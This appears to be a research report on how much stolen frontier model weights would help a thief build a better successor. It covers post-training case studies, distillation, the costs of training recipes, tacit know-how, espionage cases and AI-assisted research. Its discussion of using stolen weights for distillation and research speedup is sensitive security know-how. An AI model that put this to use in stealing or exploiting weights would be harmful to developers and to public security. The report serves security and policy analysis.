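INTELLECT-3, which the American company Prime Intellect released in late 2025, is an example of what a small group can do with someone else's weights. The company started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a pretrained model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that has 106 billion weights and uses 12 billion of them for each token. The INTELLECT-3 report lists 22 authors. They used 512 Nvidia H200 chips for two months, including trial runs. That is about 750,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.5 million to $2.3 million at $2 to $3 per chip-hour.

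Z.ai had post-trained the same base model and released the result as GLM-4.5-Air. INTELLECT-3 beat it on all six tests that Senghaas and colleagues reported. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of them.

| Test | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | GLM-4.6 | DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 88.0 | 82.0 | 90.3 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.3 | 61.5 | 73.0 | 62.5 |
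| GPQA Diamond (science) | 74.4 | 73.3 | 78.8 | 77.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 81.9 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 75.3 |

An outside team can therefore do better than a model's own developer at post-training, at least on these tests. But Prime Intellect had not caught up with Z.ai, whose newer GLM-4.6, more than three times as large, scored higher than INTELLECT-3 on five of the six tests.

It also relied on a second developer, DeepSeek. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on more than 200 billion tokens of examples, and the two main sources contained reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1. A thief could use the same examples, which are public. They may help less if the stolen model is already better than R1, for the same reason that easy tasks help less.

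The reinforcement-learning stage needed more chips for inference than for training. The team used 44 servers to generate attempts and 16 to update the weights. At each step, the model attempted each of 256 tasks 16 times, which took about 25 minutes. The team updated the weights while attempts were still under way; otherwise, each step would have taken more than twice as long.

Several reasonable approaches did not work. One published training algorithm made the scores collapse in early trials. A method of splitting long texts between chips reduced accuracy, and one for spreading the experts across chips slowed training. The trainer and the inference engine also gave noticeably different probabilities for the same tokens, even with identical weights. Senghaas and colleagues warn that this mismatch can crash a run several days after it starts. They solved it by ignoring any token whose two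 probabilities differed too much.

Prime Intellect published these findings along with its training program, so a thief can now avoid the same mistakes. Frontier laboratories have many more such results from larger runs, but they usually don't publish them.

### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor's programming tool ran other companies' models before Cursor trained its own. In March 2026 the company released Composer 2, and after users noticed references to Kimi, it confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, described the arrangement in a statement reproduced by Willison as an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, which ran the inference for Cursor's reinforcement learning.

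Cassano said Cursor started from another company's model because it was faster. If Cursor had learned to pretrain first, it would have taken very long to produce anything users could try. Moonshot's weights let it work on the later stages first and learn to pretrain afterwards, and a thief could do the same with stolen weights.

Cursor began with continued pretraining on a large dataset that was mostly code. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company used most of the computing power on texts of 32,000 tokens, then extended the length to 256,000 and fine-tuned the model on selected programming tasks. To test whether this stage was worthwhile, Cursor ran a smaller experiment in which it gave a model with 30 billion weights three different amounts of extra pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The lower the loss after the earlier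 stages, the higher the model scored after reinforcement learning. A thief would need similar trials to decide how to divide a limited budget.

Reinforcement learning brought numerical problems. K2.5 sends each token to 8 of 384 experts. A tiny rounding difference between the inference engine and the trainer can change which experts are picked, so the trainer may adjust an expert that had no part in the answer. Cursor fixed this by recording the inference engine's choices and using them in the trainer. In another case, a fast approximate form of division made training fail after about a hundred steps with one 4-bit number format but was harmless with an 8-bit format, so developers need failed runs to learn which shortcuts are safe.

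Cursor had resources that few thieves could match. Cassano said it had tens of thousands of GPUs, and an engineer from Fireworks spent much of several months helping with the infrastructure. Each cluster could run hundreds of thousands of coding environments, and Cursor kept a copy of its own product running so that the model could train with the real tools. Cursor also retrains its models every few hours, using signs of whether customers were pleased with an answer. A thief doesn't have these customers, though a large company or a government might have another source of realistic work.

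The gains depend on the test:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (tasks from Cursor's own engineers) | 36.0 | 61.3 | Not comparable, since Cursor had made the test harder |
| Terminal-Bench (work on the command line) | 47.3 in Cursor's test, 50.8 in Moonshot's | 61.7 | 69.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (fixing faults in public code) | 65.1 in Cursor's test, 73.0 in Moonshot's | 73.7 | 79.8 |

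Composer 2 beats K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual by more than eight points using Cursor's score for K2.5, but by less than one point using Moonshot's. K2.5 presumably did worse with Cursor's tools because it had not been trained to use them, while Composer 2 had. So some of the improvement came from fitting the model to one product. The gain on Terminal-Bench, more than ten points even by Moonshot's figure, is better evidence that Composer 2 had become more capable. Composer 2.5 scored higher still on both public tests.

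Cursor built its own benchmark, CursorBench, because it found public ones a poor guide. Public benchmarks take their tasks from public code, so models may have seen the solutions in training. The tasks are also small, with a median solution that changes 7 to 10 lines in two widely used benchmarks, compared with 181 in CursorBench. A thief who trained a model against easy public benchmarks could pick the wrong version without noticing, and stolen weights don't include better ones.

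The improvements also took more computing power than the original model. A Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from its base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). That means Cursor added about three times as much as Moonshot had used. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* puts the company's own share at 85 per cent, or nearly six times the base. The free weights therefore saved Cursor 15 to 25 per cent of the total compute. A thief might save a larger share, because more of the developer's computing would already have gone into a stolen frontier model. But a thief who wanted a comparable improvement might also have to add more.

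Composer 2.5 reached third place on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. It scored 69.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench, still well behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 82.7 per cent. Cursor trained it only for software engineering, whereas a successor to a general frontier model would have to improve at everything.

Cursor still lacked the hardware to build a better general model. In April 2026 it announced a partnership with SpaceX and wrote that it had been "bottlenecked by compute". A month later it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business behind the Grok models. That model would use ten times as much total compute, on a cluster equivalent to a million Nvidia H100 chips. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reports that the first joint model came out in July. SpaceX completed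 its purchase of Cursor in August and later renamed it, according to *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026).

Cursor's progress suggests that a well-funded thief could learn reinforcement learning and continued pretraining on a stolen model, then use that experience to train an original one. Cursor went from its first agentic coding model to a from-scratch training run in less than a year, but it needed another company's cluster and had a staff of specialists from the beginning.

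### Distillation and Open-R1

A thief could instead use the stolen model as a teacher for a different one. Someone who distils a model through a public service usually sees only its answers and has to get around the provider's limits. With the weights, the thief can also read the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The student can then learn to match the whole distribution, for example by minimising Σ p(x) log(p(x) ÷ q(x)), where p is the teacher's probability for token x and q is the student's. This gives the student much more information per token than the chosen token alone.

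Cursor used this method within a single model, Composer 2. The model has extra layers that predict several tokens ahead to speed up inference, and Cursor trained them to reproduce the main model's exact probabilities.

Distillation normally produces a cheaper model that is somewhat worse than its teacher, so it isn't enough to build a successor, but it can be a first step. INTELLECT-3 was trained on R1's written reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. It beat R1 on four of the six tests with less than a sixth as many weights, but did worse on the two hardest sets of expert questions. Its pretraining, which Z.ai did, also contributed to these results.

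Recreating a model's training recipe is a separate task. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025 with a report on its method, but not the training data or code. Within days, the American company Hugging Face started a public project, *Open-R1*, to recreate both. Its announcement listed things that neither the weights nor the report explained, including how DeepSeek had assembled its reasoning data and which training settings worked best.

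Hugging Face planned first to use R1 to teach smaller models, as DeepSeek had done, then to rebuild the reinforcement learning that had taught a pretrained model to reason, and finally to run the whole sequence from a pretrained model to a finished one. In late May 2025, after four months, it announced that it had completed the first step. It had collected 350,000 checked examples of R1's reasoning and used them to train a model with 7 billion weights that performed about as well as DeepSeek's own small version.

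Open-R1 first finished the step for which R1 itself could supply the missing data. The other steps required tasks, graders and training settings, none of which R1's weights provided directly. Open-R1 was an open project with limited resources, so its pace is weak evidence of what a determined government could do. By the end of that year, Prime Intellect had published a complete large-scale recipe for reinforcement learning, but it had designed the recipe itself rather than reconstructing DeepSeek's.

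### Pretraining a better model from scratch

A thief starting a new pretraining run uses the stolen model mainly as an example. Its architecture shows which of many possible designs the developer chose, and the model can also write or filter training data. David Banerjee's blog post, which he describes as hastily written, takes the pessimistic view that weights reveal the architecture and little else about research methods, unless the model was trained on its developer's internal documents (Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*).

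How much is missing depends on how much work goes into choosing a recipe before the final run. Epoch AI estimated this from OpenAI's spending in 2024. According to press reports based on investor documents, OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training and recorded another $1 billion for research computing, a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years, which put research computing in 2024 at $2 billion and total research and development computing at $5 billion. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, cost about $500 million, or 9.6 per cent of that total. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

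The estimate is rough because the documents included projections for the last quarter and Epoch AI had to infer the size of each run. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives $130 million, and the high ones give nearly $1.2 billion. Even the high result is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so it is fairly safe to conclude that final runs were a minority of the cost.

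Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. From documents the companies published when they sold shares in January 2026, Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for about 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million in research computing and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the actual computation than of the spending, because experiments often leave chips idle. OpenAI's total computing budget has also grown to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its split between final runs and other research may have changed.

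A thief who takes the weights avoids paying for the final training run. They also get some of the benefit of the other 90 per cent of the spending, because the weights reflect every successful experiment that influenced the model. But they can't tell which decisions mattered, which alternatives the developer had rejected, or what it planned to try next. If they want a larger model, they have to work out again how the learning rate, data mixture and number of experts should change with size.

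Denain and Wu give a reason this might cost less than it did the first time: a company behind the frontier can skip many experiments by learning from publications, rumours and the behaviour of other companies' models. If that is right, followers should use a larger share of their computing for final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The saving would also shrink as the thief caught up, because a thief with the best model in the world would have only the developer they stole it from left to imitate.

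OpenAI staff have said that repeating a result is much easier than reaching it the first time. In *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a recorded discussion OpenAI published in April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 with everything the company had learned since. Alex Paino, who had worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, thought it might take five to ten people. Altman said GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds. Daniel Selsam, another researcher, added that just knowing something is possible makes it much easier to do.

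Those five to ten people would have had OpenAI's data, code, cluster and colleagues, as well as two years of experience since GPT-4's release. The remark is therefore weak evidence of what a thief's team of the same size could do. But it does suggest that a laboratory gradually records the know-how behind its older achievements in software and written procedures, which a small group can use and an intruder could copy.

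The next model is harder to build, even for the laboratory that made the last one. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on precisely the same stack as GPT-4. A thief with GPT-4's weights and all its training code would therefore still have had to change the system before trying to train a model of GPT-4.5's size.

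## How much of a laboratory's know-how is unwritten, and how easily does it travel?

A thief who wants to build on a stolen model needs know-how that is not in the file, and there are two views of what that know-how consists of. On one view, the most valuable part is a handful of short technical secrets that an employee could give away in conversation, so a thief with the weights may need only one talkative researcher. The older studies of lasers and bombs suggest instead that the advantage lies in large pipelines and in the habits and judgement of the people who run them. No conversation could convey this, so the thief would need years, or a good part of the laboratory's staff.

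### Secrets that fit into ten minutes

The best-known claim about short secrets comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by Gladstone AI, an American company that studies AI and national security. The report draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. According to the report, the current and former laboratory researchers among them generally believe that some single insights could let a rival train frontier models ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. In the report's hypothetical example, a model that would cost $10 billion to train with public methods, including the cost of the cluster, would cost $1 billion with the secret.

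The ten-minute figure is not a measurement either. Later in the same report the conversation takes five minutes, and RAND's researchers give the example of a 30-minute call in the list of themes they used to sort their workshop notes. The exact length matters little compared with the tenfold gain, which is a very large claim. At the rate RAND cites, a halving every eight months, a tenfold gain takes log₂ 10 × 8, or about 27 months, so one short secret would have to provide as much gain as more than two years of the whole field's work.

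Harris and Harris cite DeepSeek's V3 as evidence that such secrets exist. They say three simple ideas together improved its efficiency more than tenfold: a new way of dividing the model into experts, a compressed record of earlier tokens, and the prediction of several tokens at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more cautious. They write that algorithmic innovations, including distillation from reasoning models, explain DeepSeek's success "at least in part".

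A clearer example of a short, valuable secret is the rule for dividing a training budget, which RAND's report also lists. Training a conventional model takes about C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed C must choose between a larger model and more data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised putting most extra computing power into a larger model. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that N and D should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per weight. With D = 20N, the recommended number of weights for a given C is N = √(C ÷ 120).

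DeepMind tested the rule on a training budget of about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, for which it recommends a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The resulting model, Chinchilla, beat the company's earlier model, Gopher, on most tests. Gopher took about as much computing power to train but had four times as many weights, so it was also more expensive to run. DeepMind needed more than 400 training runs to find the rule, but anyone who knows it can explain it in a minute.

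### Confidential or tacit?

A secret that someone can tell in ten minutes is confidential but not tacit, because the speaker could equally have written it down. Only loyalty, a contract or the fear of a lawsuit keeps it inside the company. The claim by Harris and Harris could therefore be correct even if most of a laboratory's know-how is impossible to explain.

Their claim also assumes that the conversation takes place between experts. The explanation can be short because the listener supplies the rest. Someone who hears "20 tokens per weight" can act on it only if they already have a cluster, trillions of tokens of usable data, working training code, and enough experience to notice when a run is going wrong for some other reason. Collins's physicists couldn't build the laser even though they had the equations for its electrodes.

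A training pipeline can be large without being tacit. At 40 characters per line, a pipeline of 50,000 lines takes up two megabytes, less than many photographs, and a thief who reached it could copy it in a second. Running it on different machines is harder, because it may fail for reasons its developers never had to think about. Prime Intellect's team found that small differences between two programs could crash a run several days after it began. A newcomer with the code might not know to look for such a fault.

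| Kind of know-how | Example | How it gets out | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and easy to explain | The number of training tokens per weight | A conversation, a slide or a publication | A cluster, data and working code |
| Long but written down | A training pipeline | Copied files | People who can adapt and repair it |
| Unwritten, but possible to explain | Which settings ruined earlier runs | Someone who was there and remembers | A similar enough model for the lesson to apply |
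| Hard to put into words | A sense of when to abandon a run | Working alongside people who have it | Time, and failed runs of their own |

Most arguments about "algorithmic secrets" concern the top half of this table, while Gilli and Gilli's argument that fighter aircraft are hard to copy rests mainly on the bottom half. People who disagree about how easily know-how travels may be thinking of different rows.

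### RAND's study of algorithmic insights

The RAND study, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026, is the most systematic attempt to sort this know-how. It drew on twenty experts, ten of whom attended its main event, a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, while the other ten contributed separately. Before the workshop, participants filled in worksheets on which methods of theft were feasible for attackers of different strength and how well various security measures would work. The researchers also held 45-minute interviews with eight experts.

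Most of the participants were security specialists. The list of their expertise has four entries each for security engineering and security leadership, three each for hardware security and espionage that works through people, and one each for AI research and AI safety. Such a group can judge well how information leaks out of a company, but is less qualified to judge how much a particular leak would help a rival train a model, and the researchers did not ask them to do so.

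The study's three kinds of insight, into pretraining, post-training and inference, differ in what a thief would need to use them. Pretraining insights have produced large and lasting gains, but applying and refining them often requires broad access within research teams. Many post-training and inference methods are cheap and fairly simple to use. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts the next few tokens and a large one checks them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams or even individuals could use such methods to make public models more capable. Someone with stolen weights could do the same with that model, but could not use a better pretraining recipe without a cluster large enough to pretrain on.

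The study describes each insight by six characteristics. Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard an insight is to protect, while transferability and shelf life affect how much it is worth to a thief.

| Characteristic | What it describes | When a thief benefits most |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much information the insight contains | It fits into a few lines or sentences |
| Access | How many staff need it for their work | Many people across the company use it |
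| Medium | Where it is: in code, documents, slides, weights or people's heads | It is in several of these at once |
| Observability | Whether outsiders can infer it from the product | The product reveals the idea, as with reasoning models |
| Transferability | Whether it works for other models, chips and tasks | It improves almost any model |
| Shelf life | How soon it becomes outdated or someone else finds it | It stays useful and exclusive for years |

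Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Workshop participants said that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They ranked leaks through people as the most serious threat, including unintentional leaks by employees who say too much at conferences.

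Tacit knowledge appears in this scheme only under "medium", as a place where an insight can be held. That is reasonable for planning security, since a guard has to watch people as well as files. But it leaves out the problem that concerned Collins, which is how much knowledge is lost when one person tries to pass it to another. The definition of an insight makes this omission worse, because it covers know-how that would speed up progress if a third party obtained it, and a third party can't simply obtain the know-how that is hardest to put into words.

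The authors acknowledge that recipients differ. A thief without the computing power, data and engineers to use a training recipe could still sell it to someone better equipped, or use part of it to close a specific gap.

Their discussion of security also contains some indirect evidence that practice matters. At the highest level of protection, a laboratory would divide its research into sealed compartments, and nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive ones. They expect this to be particularly difficult in AI, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. If a frontier model depended only on a few separate secrets, keeping the teams apart would hinder the laboratory much less.

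### One kilobyte and two terabytes

Secrets and weights can also be compared by their size in bytes, as Dean (2025) did in *Security Forecast* for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might overtake human abilities within a few years. He estimated that a thief would need to extract about 1 kilobyte a month to steal important algorithmic secrets and 2 terabytes a month to steal the weights. He called this a difference of around a million times, but his figures give a ratio of two billion (2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000).

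The 1-kilobyte figure comes from Dean, who defined a serious leak as the loss of a tenth of the most useful 10 kilobytes of a laboratory's new information from the past month. People speak at about 150 words a minute, and an English word takes up about six characters with its space, so 1 kilobyte is a little over a minute of speech and 10 kilobytes are about eleven minutes. Eleven minutes is close to the ten-minute conversation, but both figures are round guesses and neither confirms the other.

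As Dean's comparison suggests, a company can slow the theft of a large file by limiting how much data leaves its servers, but that limit can't stop someone from remembering a paragraph. He thought around 1,000 employees had fairly broad access to these insights and could probably reproduce them from memory.

The kilobyte is a misleading estimate of how much a thief is missing, because it counts only what someone has written or could write down, which excludes tacit knowledge. Dean's figure is also for new secrets each month, so one leak would give a rival only a single month's discoveries. To keep up, the rival would need a lasting source inside the laboratory or its own research programme.

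### What an insider learns

In May 2026 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a much lower estimate of what inside information is worth. In Buck and Anders' *How useful is the information you get*, he compared taking a job at a frontier company, where he could see what its employees see, with knowing now everything he would know as an outsider some months later. His median guess was that the job would be as useful as 2.5 months of foresight. Company staff he had asked gave a similar median, though he had not done a proper survey.

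He was judging how useful the information would be for making AI go well, which limits what we can infer about theft from his number. He considered algorithms and architecture the least important kind of inside knowledge, partly because most of what researchers know about misaligned AI doesn't depend on such details, but someone who wants to train a model needs them. His number also doesn't measure training efficiency. If it did, 2.5 months at RAND's rate of progress would save only about a fifth of the computing power needed for a given result, compared with nine tenths in the example from Harris and Harris.

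Shlegeris is also unusually well informed for an outsider. He talks to laboratory researchers all the time and says that some occasionally tell him things that sound like important leaks. Someone without such contacts would gain more months from the same job.

One part of his argument does apply to thieves. He doubts that AI companies have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. He adds in a footnote that these developers probably relied heavily on distillation, so their algorithms may be further behind than their models' abilities suggest. That gap would matter for a successor that had to surpass every existing model, because it would have no stronger model to learn from.

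Shlegeris's examples of real secrets are more informative than his estimate. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla rule before DeepMind published it, so three companies had the same short, valuable secret, and a thief could have got it from any of them. OpenAI also kept quiet about its method of training models to reason at length for about ten months before releasing o1, which used it, in September 2024. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method.

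If that story is right, an idea that takes a minute to explain stayed inside one company for most of a year, even though its staff expected it to have spread. This fits badly with Harris and Harris's advice to assume that the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret of the American laboratories. They base the advice on interviews about poor security, and say they have no specific information about which Chinese companies received the secrets. After o1's release, anyone could see that such training worked, and DeepSeek published R1 only four months later. DeepSeek already had a strong base model, a cluster and an experienced team, so it may have needed only o1's visible success and some hard thinking to develop R1.

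### Linwei Ding's documents

How people use a laboratory's know-how may be better evidence than their guesses about it. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026) reports that Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents concerned computing infrastructure: Google's TPU chips, its GPU systems, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a network card for fast communication between them. The department's description of the stolen secrets does not mention model weights or training recipes.

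While still at Google, Ding was setting up an AI company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

There is no public sign that Ding ever built the machine. His lawyer told the jury that Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, although the judge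 called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

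Ding produced nothing despite having both the documents and several years' experience at Google, but his failure has too many possible causes to be strong evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge. He had little time to try. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, and prosecutors indicted him the following March. He would also have needed a manufacturer to build Google's chips, and a supercomputer costs far more than a new company usually has. The 2,000 pages do show that Google had written down a great deal about how its infrastructure works.

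### Meta's recruits

A company that hires a rival's researchers gains skills they can't put into words as well as knowledge they can explain. Meta tried this on an unusual scale in 2025, after many developers had found its Llama 4 models disappointing. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

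In a June 30 memo to staff, which several news outlets published, Mark Zuckerberg named eleven other recruits, including seven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. According to the memo, one had pioneered reinforcement learning on chains of thought at OpenAI, the method behind o1, and another had led DeepMind's work on Gopher and Chinchilla. They knew some of the field's most valuable recent secrets, ones that can be stated briefly, and they also had years of hands-on experience.

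Sam Altman said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta, denied that he and his colleagues had received that much. Even much smaller sums would seem strange if Meta had wanted only a ten-minute conversation with each recruit. But Meta may have been paying for their future ideas, or to weaken its competitors. Hiring is also a lawful way to benefit from a rival's experience, since California law lets most employees move to a competitor, though they may not take trade secrets with them.

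In October 2026, about fifteen months after the memo, Meta introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, its most capable models so far. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 points on its Intelligence Index (*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026). It gave 65 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, 2026).

The gap seems to count against the short-secret view. Meta had recruits from several leading laboratories and was one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips. If a single secret could make training ten times more efficient, the recruits could have explained a few such secrets in their first week. The gap is what one would expect if each recruit knew only part of a large system and their former colleagues knew the rest.

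There are several other explanations, however. The recruits may have kept their old employers' secrets, as the law requires, whereas a thief's informant would not. What they knew in July 2025 would also have been well out of date by November 2026, since at RAND's rate methods improve about fourfold in sixteen months. Some left too soon to teach anyone much. Wired reported in August 2025 that two had gone back to OpenAI after less than a month.

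The comparison with Claude is also a poor fit. Only one of the eleven people in the memo came from Anthropic, and he had worked on inference. The score of 44 is for Muse Wonder, not the Full version. Meta may also have used better methods to lower costs instead of raising its top score. Muse Ember, a cheap model that Meta had added by November 9, scored 36 at about a fiftieth of the cost per task. Above all, nobody knows how Meta would have done without the recruits, and it might have been much further behind.

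Meta was also in the opposite position to a weight thief, since it had people from the leading laboratories but not those laboratories' models. Its researchers had to train a competitive model before they could improve on one. Cursor's much smaller team started from Moonshot's weights and had a better coding model within months, so Meta's recruits might have achieved more, and sooner, if they had started from a frontier model.

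## Can the stolen model supply the know-how the thief lacks?

Meta went to people for know-how, but someone with a stolen frontier model may have another source. Such a model can write code, diagnose faults and propose experiments, and the thief can run as many copies as their chips allow. If it can do the work of researchers the thief doesn't have, then being able to run the model brings part of the ability to develop it. The argument has three steps, and each rests on a premise:

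1. The thief can run the model. This assumes that they have the chips, an inference stack and the missing details of the architecture.
2. The model can do AI research and engineering. This assumes that the skill it shows on tests carries over to training large models.
3. The thief can therefore build a successor with the model's help. This assumes that they mainly lack skilled labour, rather than chips, data or findings the developer never published.

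The leaked models and open-weight releases support the claim that a thief could run the stolen model, at least if its architecture is familiar. The stolen model can't help the thief get it running, but the thief could use a public model to port the software. The rest of the argument resembles Brent and McKelvey's about biology. It is harder to judge whether a model can do AI research well enough and whether labour is what the thief lacks.

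### A model that speeds up research

In April 2025, Harris and Harris expected that AI would soon do most or all AI research. People inside a frontier laboratory had told them that AI already wrote up to half of the laboratory's code. If Harris and Harris are right, a laboratory's code and training techniques matter as much as its weights only until AI does most of the research, because a thief could then have the stolen model devise new techniques.

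Dean's forecast for the AI 2027 scenario includes a theft of this kind. China trails the leading American company by about six months until early 2027, when it steals the company's most advanced model, Agent-2, and uses it to speed up its own research. The theft significantly narrows the American lead. The American government finds out within a month, and the company tightens its security. The scenario is fictional, so it shows what its writers found plausible in 2025 but is not evidence that a stolen model would help this much.

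Banerjee argues that theft is most valuable when the model is unreleased and greatly accelerates research. In his example, OpenAI uses an internal GPT-8 that makes its AI research five times as fast, and a country that steals the model gets the same speedup. He thinks a model without this effect might not be worth as much to steal. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, makes a similar case and adds that a stolen internal model could provide training data for the next one. If the model were released, the thief could often pay for the same research help, unless the provider blocked them.

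The thief would probably not get the full fivefold gain, because the gain depends on how much of the work the model can speed up. If the model makes a share p of the work k times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k) times as fast. If the model does 90 per cent of a developer's work ten times as fast as people would, the developer's project becomes 5.3 times as fast. A thief with a small cluster might spend 40 per cent of the time waiting for experiments to finish, which the model can't shorten. If the model did the other 60 per cent ten times as fast, the thief's project would become 2.2 times as fast.

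### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of research skill, the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Its eight tasks were kept secret so that no model could train on them. They include selecting pretraining data, pretraining language models, fine-tuning, and modelling people's preferences, so they overlap with what a thief would have to do to build a successor.

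The tested model describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result. The tested model then designs the next experiment. It has 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Nvidia, and gave them the same time limits and Opus 4.8 to write their code. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

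The main result is a ratio called the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed ÷ chip hours the model needed

The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach the lower of their two final scores, divided by the time the model took to reach it. If the expert took all 40 hours and the model passed that score after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run with it cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

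This is good evidence that a weight file can contain some of the judgement that researchers find hard to put into words. Choosing the next experiment is a large part of what an experienced researcher contributes, and on these tasks a thief would get that skill with the model.

Because a fixed agent ran the experiments, the score doesn't reflect the tested model's own programming ability. This seems to have made little difference. When Opus 4.8 also ran the experiments itself, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when the fixed agent ran them, a gap well within the margin of error.

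The small size of the tasks is a more serious limitation. An experiment on one chip can't reproduce the faults that appear when thousands of chips train a single model for weeks. Every task also had a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and it may understate the model's ability, because the experts it was competing against could see their scores.

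An AI classifier also sorted 540 of the models' final solutions by originality. It found no component that was new to the published literature, either in these or in the experts' solutions. Of the experts' solutions, 72 per cent combined known methods, 20 per cent followed an existing recipe and 8 per cent changed a known method. For a thief behind the frontier, skilled use of known methods may be enough for quite a while.

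The experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Experienced researchers also avoid running some experiments by predicting how they will turn out, and models are still far from perfect at this. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models have closed about half the gap between assuming the score will stay the same as last time and making the best prediction that the randomness of training allows.

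The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If the lag in research is similar, a stolen model would be roughly four or five times as efficient with experiments as the best model a thief could download. But the models' final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months, so recent models have mainly become faster at reaching good results.

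### Research without a quick score

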